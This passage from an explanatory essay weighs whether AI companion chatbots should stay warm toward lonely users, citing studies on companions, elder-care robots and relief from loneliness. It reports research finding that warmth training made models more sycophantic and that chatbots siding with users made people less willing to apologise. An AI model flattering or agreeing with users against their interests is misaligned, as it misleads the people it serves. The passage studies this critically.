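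Intervening could also do isolated people more harm than good. Knox and colleagues accept that companions may help people who can't get mental health care or feel too ashamed to seek it, and people whose disabilities make it hard to take part in social life. They mention ElliQ, a tabletop robot for people over 60 that helps them keep in touch with relatives. Without a chatbot, someone who rarely has visitors may go a whole evening without talking to anyone.

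A colder chatbot may be worse at relieving loneliness. If a law or a cautious company replaced the caring companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with the formal assistant, lonely users would lose about three quarters of the immediate relief, which is worth something even if it doesn't last until morning.

This is a stronger argument for keeping warmth than for keeping agreement. Knox and colleagues point out that a chatbot can stay friendly while correcting a user or refusing a harmful request. Cheng and colleagues' experiments also suggest that a chatbot's verdict, more than its tone, makes people less willing to apologise. Warmth and agreement may be difficult to separate, because training models to be warm also made them more sycophantic in Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's study. A company would have to reward replies that are warm and also challenge the user, such as telling the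 woman that she must have been very hurt to hang up and that her sister may be lying awake as well.
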